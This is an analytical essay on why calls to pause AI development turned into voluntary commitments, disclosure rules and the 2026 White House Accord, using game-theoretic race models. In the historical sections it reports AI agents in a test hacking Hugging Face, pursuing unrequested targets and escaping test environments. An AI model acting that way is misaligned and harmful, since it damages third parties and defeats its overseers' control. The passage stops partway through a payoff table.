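# Why proposed pauses in AI development tend to give way to weaker licensing or compromise regimes

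## What a pause, a licence and a voluntary commitment are

A pause in AI development, or moratorium, is a halt to a defined kind of AI work, for a set time or until some condition is met. Researchers and campaigners have repeatedly called for one since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of several large AI companies came out in favour of at least slowing down. The measures that governments and companies adopted in those years were mostly milder: public promises that no law enforces, laws that require developers to disclose information, and short reviews before release. These measures came after the calls for a pause, but it is harder to tell whether the difficulties of pausing led to them, since legislators might have passed the same disclosure laws even if nobody had asked for a pause.

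### Why large training runs are the usual target

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train these systems by using specialised chips to process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters) until it performs well. Compute usually means the chips, data centres and electricity needed for this.

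Most proposals for a pause would forbid training runs above some amount of compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog account of a 2023 debate among people who take AI's dangers seriously, lists this among the few points they roughly agreed on. Governments would ban models that used more training compute than, for example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. They would also monitor high-performance chips to catch domestic violators, and refuse to sell chips to countries that did not join the pause.

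Compute is a convenient target because it is physical and an inspector can measure it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that frontier development may continue to need large clusters of chips, which are relatively easy to monitor. Better algorithms are much harder to monitor, and they let developers get the same capability from less hardware, so the campaign group PauseAI also suggests limits on publishing training algorithms. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected laboratories to get around one by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

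A halt to training also differs from a halt to release. Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, worried that a voluntary six-month pause would be a smokescreen, with companies working as before and only releasing their products slightly later. He favoured banning some things immediately, but could not support any concrete pause proposed at the time because the proposals lacked clear criteria, buy-in from the companies and states that mattered, and a workable way to monitor or enforce the pause.

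### The regimes, from strictest to loosest

The arrangements on offer differ most usefully in who has to prove what before work may go on.

| Regime | What the rule forbids | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | The defined work, for good | No proof is enough; only repeal reopens the work |
| Conditional moratorium | The defined work, until a condition holds | Those who want to build must show that the condition holds |
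| Fixed-term pause | The defined work, until a date | Nobody proves anything; work resumes on the date unless someone wins an extension |
| Pacing | Progress faster than safety work can follow | The developer must satisfy outside evaluators that safeguards have kept up |
| Licensing | Development or release without approval | The developer must satisfy an authority about itself or about a particular system |
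| Mandatory testing | Going ahead without the required tests | The developer must show that it ran the tests, and must pass only if the law sets a pass mark |
| Disclosure | Withholding specified information | The developer must publish; it need not show that the system is safe |
| Voluntary commitment | Nothing | The developer answers to public opinion |

Hardly anyone proposes the measure in the top row for AI in general. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an Australian Institute of International Affairs paper critical of pausing, concedes that the thoughtful version of a pause is a conditional, coordinated slowdown at the frontier that starts when systems cross agreed risk thresholds.

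The best-known conditional moratorium concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a call to prohibit its development. According to the text reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the signatories wanted the prohibition to last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the attempt. These conditions put the burden on those who want to build it. But the drafters named no body to decide when either condition had been met, and without one a conditional moratorium could last indefinitely or end whenever a government found it convenient.

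A fixed-term pause puts the burden on no one, which may be why it had so few supporters in the 2023 debate. The organisers could not find a participant to defend a plain six-month halt, even though many had signed that year's open letter asking for one. The participants preferred versions with more structure. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous and use their lead over rivals to do safety research. In a "regulatory" pause, everyone stops until a regulator exists that can examine new models. The regulatory pause is designed to end in licensing, so licensing that followed it would be the intended result.

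Pacing is the newest of these terms. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, defines it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would take adequate time to make models safe, and third parties would confirm that they had. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", Amodei writes. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

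Pacing can also include a full pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which two firms each choose a speed of development between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate between those two speeds, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds it. Firms that pace keep the leading firm's capability level with safety knowledge. If they start moderately ahead of it, they stop completely and wait for a time equal to the gap divided by the rate of safety progress. With a gap of 2 and a rate of 0.4, the wait is five units of time. Disaster remains possible during the wait because the models that are already too capable keep running.

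Rules that resemble ordinary regulation come below pacing. In the 2023 debate, Manheim envisioned an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, with a fast track for small systems and close scrutiny of frontier ones. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* notes that some licensing proposals would also cover key hardware. Licensing, testing, disclosure and speed limits are all middle regimes, meaning arrangements between a pause and no rules, and legislators can combine them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

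The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, is a voluntary commitment, the weakest of the three. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

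The ranking is rough. A licensing authority that never grants a licence is in effect imposing a ban. Astral Codex Ten's example is San Francisco, where officials approve almost no new housing. A six-month pause that companies may ignore restricts them less than a disclosure law backed by fines.

In American politics, "moratorium" can also mean a pause on AI regulation, which is nearly the opposite of a pause on development. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. A machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, wrongly describes that vote as a political rejection of pausing AI. The senators were protecting the states' power to restrain AI companies. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, covers a later White House proposal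 with a similar aim, to override state AI laws. Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected the text in July 2026.

### Four measures of giving way

A proposal gives way when its scope narrows, its duration shortens, its legal force weakens, or the burden of proof moves from the developer to the regulator. A single proposal could change in all four ways.

Suppose a bill bars anyone in the country from training a model above a set amount of compute until a scientific panel accepts the developer's evidence that people can keep the model under control. Directors who break the rule go to prison. In committee, members exempt military projects and models that a company uses only in-house, which narrows the bill to products for sale. To win over the finance ministry, the sponsors replace the open-ended halt with a 90-day wait before each release. When the bill still lacks the votes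 to pass, they withdraw it and accept a signed pledge from the five largest developers to observe the 90 days, with no prison terms or fines for breaking it.

The pledge's detailed terms shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government. Under the bill, a panel that could not reach a decision kept the model switched off. Under the pledge, a developer gives its model to a government agency, which has 90 days to demonstrate a danger. If the agency finds nothing, or has too few staff to look, the release goes ahead. Even if the tests were identical, inconclusive results, which are common for frontier AI, would block a model under the bill and allow its release under the pledge.

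The measures do not always move together. If a permanent licensing law replaced a request for a voluntary six-month pause, developers could do more than under the pause, but the law would last longer and carry more legal force. Whether that counts as a retreat depends on which measure matters most. Policies can also become stricter. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to moratoria on above-ground nuclear tests and on some genetic engineering that were supposed to be temporary but became permanent. A proposal that no government ever took up failed rather than gave way in this sense, and whatever came later may have had other origins.

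### Two games

Much of the argument over why pauses weaken relies on the idea of an equilibrium. This is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, even if the outcome is nobody's favourite. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about being together. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, because either friend would end up alone by switching.

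Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out two versions of the AI race. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 2 each, even though they would get 3 each if both paused.

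**Trust game (stag hunt)**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by copying B. If B pauses, A gets 5 from pausing and 3 from racing, and if B races, A gets 0 from pausing and 1 from racing. There are two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should pause if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to pause.

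Diplomacy can help in the trust game because talks, inspections and visible first steps can raise A's confidence that B will hold back, and with enough confidence A will pause too. In the prisoner's dilemma, convincing A that B will pause only shows A that racing will yield 4 points instead of 2, so the payoffs themselves have to change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw this distinction between verification, which gives each side information about the other's compliance, and enforcement, which increases the penalty for cheating. Suppose a treaty reliably takes 1.5 points from any party that races. In the first table, racing against a pausing rival then yields 2.5 points, less than the 3 from pausing. If both race, each gets 0.5, which is still better than pausing alone. The penalty has turned the dilemma into a trust game, so diplomacy can now help.

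Nobody measured the payoffs in either table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the first table to people who favour racing. They argue for the second because they doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate the loser, think racing raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone, and expect cooperation to lower it. A reader who rejects those premises keeps the first table and may not see a dilemma at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn 68 points each over the whole race and two careful players earn 59 each, before counting the chance that recklessness wipes out everything a player has earned. Mutual caution gives the better result only when that chance exceeds about 13 per cent, so players who think it is lower have no reason to negotiate.

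Journalists tend to use the first table. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. That is true in both tables, because a player that pauses alone gets zero in each. A collective appeal for a slowdown is also consistent with both, because everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race in either game. To tell which table applies, we would need to know what a laboratory or government would do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped.

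## What followed the calls to pause or slow AI, 2023 to 2026

### The six-month letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and said governments should "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

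The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the six-month pause to write shared protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large stocks of compute, watermarks on AI output, independent audits and liability for harm.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing OpenAI's schedule, not agreeing to the letter's request. He also said the letter lacked technical nuance. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, well before the requested six-month pause would have ended.

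No government imposed the moratorium either. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the end of March, but for reasons unrelated to the letter. It objected to how OpenAI handled personal data and to the lack of age checks.

The first substantial American response came on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect model parameters from theft, share information about risks and develop watermarks. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models then on the market. This was almost the same threshold as the letter's, but the letter called for a pause in training above it, while the commitments let training continue and asked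 for tests before release.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to tell the government when they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly a fifth of that threshold. Developers did not need approval to go ahead. A year later, the Biden-Harris Administration's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) counted more than a hundred actions that federal agencies had completed on schedule under the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

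Two days after Biden's order, the British government opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments, without China, made an agreement with leading companies to test new models before release, which was also voluntary. A successor summit took place in Paris in February 2025. In a statement on it, Anthropic welcomed promises from more than 16 developers to follow safety plans and said governments needed to enforce the transparency of those plans.

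These measures were weaker than the proposed pause in some ways and stronger in others. The scope narrowed, since companies could train whatever they liked if they tested and reported. The duration grew, because the July commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them. Biden's reporting duty had more legal force than a voluntary pause would have had, but far less than the government moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback. Developers bore almost none of the burden of proof, since they had to run tests but no result legally obliged them to stop.

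The letter's other requests were more successful. Within eight months, watermarking, outside testing and compute tracking had all appeared in the July commitments or the executive order. If these measures were the real aim, the signatories got much of what they wanted, at least until January 2025.

### The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely and public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

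The statement was a smaller request than the letter's in that companies could go on training models far better than GPT-4 as long as they were not building superintelligence. But it called for a prohibition, which was much more than the voluntary halt the letter had first called for. It was also harder to apply than a compute limit because it defined its target by what the finished system could do, and a company can always say that the model it is training will fall short of that.

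No government had imposed such a prohibition by September 2026, when the UN General Assembly opened its 81st session with AI high on the agenda. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, recounts that week from the point of view of the Future of Life Institute, which he heads. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected international governance of AI. On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards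 for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted "practical solutions". He first proposed licensing, which would require companies to guarantee before development, and again before release, that their systems were safe and controllable. He also wanted liability, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and he wanted countries to shut non-compliant companies out of their markets. The only halt on his list applied to "the most dangerous capabilities", above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI.

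The organisation behind both earlier appeals now put a middle regime, which included a narrower halt, at the top of its list. This was not clearly a retreat, because the list did not withdraw the 2025 statement, and a licence that requires a guarantee of control leaves the burden of proof on the developer and could work as a ban. Other campaigners kept to the simpler demand. That same week, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

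The 2025 statement looks more like a proposal that failed than one that was weakened. Governments that declared in favour of human control shared its concern, but it is hard to identify a law or treaty from the following eleven months that began as its proposed prohibition on superintelligence. California's governor signed the state's disclosure law for frontier developers on 29 September 2025, about three weeks before the statement appeared, so that law did not begin as the prohibition.

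### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The third appeal came from inside the industry. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay in which he defined pacing. He had not supported the earlier pause. He writes that the idea "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

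Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face attack had involved a swarm of agents that pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it making models safe.

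His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some of this coordination is legally difficult.
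- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The essay said explicitly that pacing was not a halt.

Amodei's rivals were receptive. Within two days, Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Later that month, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu noted that the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

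Karpf was unpersuaded. He accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and not worried enough to delay its own listing. He objected mainly to the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes sit alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replied that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with the threat of heavy fines.

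Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its engineers earned, they would depend on the company they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thought the likely result was something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse.

The argument about pay is the stronger part of this criticism because it applies to any evaluator funded by the industry, regardless of anyone's motives. On government force, Amodei and Karpf partly agreed, since neither wanted to leave evaluation to each company's goodwill. Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and Karpf objected that the compulsory rules would be the ones Anthropic already followed.

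### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

International coordination came first, but it was limited. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 25 September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, economic officials from both countries had met in New York before the summit and discussed early warnings of AI threats.

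ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Where the Chinese text has "AI", the White House text has "Super Intelligence (SI)". Trump disliked the word AI, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use the new term instead. In White House documents from that autumn, "super intelligence" therefore means AI in general, not the superhuman systems that signatories of the 2025 statement wanted to prohibit.

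ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts considered the working-level contacts worthwhile. A channel like this is useful once something has gone wrong. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese servers during a test, for example, Washington could explain that it had not ordered an attack. The agreement does not commit either country to slow down. The channel might build a little of the confidence that matters in a trust game, but it does not let either country inspect the other's training runs, so it cannot show whether the other is holding back.

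In his November essay, Amodei applauded the hotline. He had asked governments only to "attempt to coordinate" as far as possible, a low bar that a hotline arguably meets, even though it does nothing to solve the problem of verification.

### The White House Accord beside the essay

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as signatories. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI as its president. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

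The accord begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Amodei had based his case for pacing on the argument that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and that part of the remedy therefore required companies to act together. Making each company responsible for itself does not change those incentives.

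The documents are closest on outside evaluators. The accord's third layer has each company "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Amodei had also asked for continuing access, incident reports and scrutiny of how companies train their models, but the accord's clause mentions none of these. It also leaves open who decides what the controls should achieve. If the company writes its own controls, an evaluator could find them working as intended and still think them far too weak.

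The accord covers internal controls in more detail than Amodei's three steps do. Its first layer requires companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack into systems. Mascellino connects that wording to recent disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about models that got beyond their test environments. The second layer is an internal team that checks the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and outside evaluators and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

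**Common standards and speed.** The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. This covers the common standards in Amodei's step on coordination among democracies, but that step also included a limit on the rate of unchecked progress. None of the four layers contains such a limit, so a company could carry out all four and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed.

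Amodei wanted governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. The accord says only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that the companies will take the steps whether or not that happens.

Amodei's plan extended to authoritarian governments, but Trump was the only head of government to sign the accord, and all six companies are American. The incident channel with China was a separate agreement.

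The accord was weaker on some points, though not on outside assessment. Only Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, but by the end of the month six companies had promised some form of outside assessment. In November, Amodei wrote that the accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry" and that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, but he still wanted legislation.

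Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the companies' promises. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for anyone to come and get into them. That claim seems at odds with the accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders getting into the models.

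The people involved disagreed about whether the work was finished. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Basu reports that Amodei did too. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Basu thought he was treating the work as finished. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

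### Who asked, and what caused what

The calls for a pause and the calls for pacing came from largely different people. Researchers and campaigners led the appeals of 2023 and 2025. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign the 2023 letter, and some of them backed pacing in 2026. Musk is a notable exception, since he signed the 2023 letter, welcomed Amodei's essay and signed the accord. Amodei never wanted the 2023 pause, so he was not retreating from it when he signed the accord, though the accord gave him less than he had asked for seventeen days earlier.

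The order of events does not prove that the calls for a pause, or the difficulty of carrying one out, produced the milder measures. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject months before the 2023 letter, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Governments might well have asked for testing and reporting without any letter. In 2026, Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for writing, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. The attack could have led to both documents even if neither had influenced the other.

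The link is most plausible for the accord, because the White House summit followed within weeks of the executives' public calls to slow down. Even there, the calls may have made the rules stricter, since Trump had resisted new AI regulation and might otherwise have asked the companies for nothing. To show that the accord was a diluted slowdown, one would need evidence that the negotiators considered limits on speed and dropped them, but the accord records only what they agreed to.

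| | Letter of March 2023 | Statement of October 2025 | Essay of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request** | Six-month pause on training above GPT-4, with a government moratorium as fallback | Prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions hold | Pacing through evaluators, limits on speed and international coordination |
| **What came after** | Voluntary commitments, an executive order, the Bletchley declaration | UN speeches and a 22-country declaration on human control | The White House Accord and the US-China incident channel |
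| **Scope** | Narrower: testing and reporting, with no halt to training | No prohibition adopted | Narrower: controls and audits, with no limit on speed |
| **Duration** | Longer on paper, though the order lasted under 15 months | No prohibition adopted | No fixed term in either |
| **Legal force** | Stronger than a voluntary pause, weaker than a moratorium | No prohibition adopted | Weaker: Amodei wanted evaluators required by law, and the accord is voluntary |
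| **Burden of proof** | Developers test and report, but need not show that a model is safe | No prohibition adopted | Weaker: evaluators check a company's controls, not whether it took enough time |

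## Why rivals keep racing when both fear the result

Countries can end up in an arms race that none of them wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this process, known as the security dilemma, in a 1978 article. One country arms because it feels unsafe. Its neighbour feels threatened and arms in turn, and both end up spending more without being any safer. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND Corporation study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that this happens especially when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. They often do in AI, where a model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own country's software can find the same flaws in another country's.

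Unlike a tank, an AI system could escape control and harm its builder as badly as the builder's rival. Researchers have used game theory to work out when this shared danger would slow everyone down, and the answer depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

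A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity towards the rival if a rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
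| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger because each team becomes less likely to win. Reducing safety only hurts a team in the cases where it would have won anyway, so a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by doing so than a team with a one-in-two chance.

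As an exception, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the chance is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take large risks here, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is right behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are more careful because they cannot tell whether a small cut in precautions would put them ahead. Armstrong and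 colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this second case, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. If it falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team race above, the risks drop from 33 to 19 per cent and from 42 to 23 per cent.

The model makes two assumptions that favour racing. First, the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage can decide the race. Second, a team that hates its rival as much as the model allows considers a disaster no worse than that rival's success. The second assumption is strange if the disaster is human extinction.

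### Two kinds of information

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the first assumption by adding luck. In its model, the state with the better score is more likely to win, but not certain to. How much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is zero, all states are equally likely to win, and as it grows, the race approaches the 2013 model.

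More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. A race in which states know each other's capabilities is riskier than one in which each knows only its own, but only when decisiveness is high (above 6 in the plotted example). Below that level, the benefit of states discovering that they are far apart, and relaxing, outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close.

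Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American intelligence could not verify the claim, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik instead intensified competition by giving the Americans public proof that a close rival was ahead, and they launched their own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how the mechanism could work and did not test the model on a full set of races.

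In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study what firms know about whether a rival has stopped, which is different from knowing how capable it is. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides, irreversibly, to stop. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. At first, each firm wants to continue whatever the other does. Eventually, a little more development adds more risk than profit, even for a firm whose rival has stood still. After that, each firm would rather stop if the other stops too.

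If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past the point where each would want to stop if the other did, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop too. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes also becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops alone gives its rival a long, profitable lead. With faster but imperfect detection, both firms eventually stop, although each would prefer to stop second.

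A firm may also keep racing because it suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would prefer a joint stop from the outset, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. When trust is intermediate, an immediate stop and a race to disaster are both possible. Better detection can at first do harm here, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for that to happen.

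Two AI executives described this situation at Davos in January 2026. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Their answers suggest a trust game, but they are weak evidence because a chief executive can say yes to a hypothetical without committing to anything.

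### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel and colleagues relax the other assumption of the 2013 model by letting a catastrophe be much worse than losing. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses either to pause, which carries no risk, or to race. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- **The capability gap, Δ,** is the leader's head start. It is 0 when the two are level.
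- **The winner's advantage, W,** is how much better it is to reach superintelligence first than to see the rival do so safely. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the states do not care who wins.
- **The cost of losing control, C,** is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Uncertainty, σ,** is how much luck matters. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

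If a state chooses safety level s and its rival chooses r, the state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The first bracket covers a win. With probability s the winner's system is safe and the state gets 1, and with probability 1 − s it loses C. The second bracket covers a loss, when the rival's precautions determine whether the state gets the consolation prize of 1 − W or shares in the catastrophe. The chance of winning is:

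P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + r − s)/σ))

Here d is the state's own lead, which is Δ for the leader and −Δ for the laggard. A state therefore gains as much from giving up 0.15 of safety as from adding 0.15 to its lead.

They set the risk from racing at 15 per cent, so s is 0.85 for racing and 1 for pausing. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.1 and C is 2. Each cell gives state A's payoff, then state B's.

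| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
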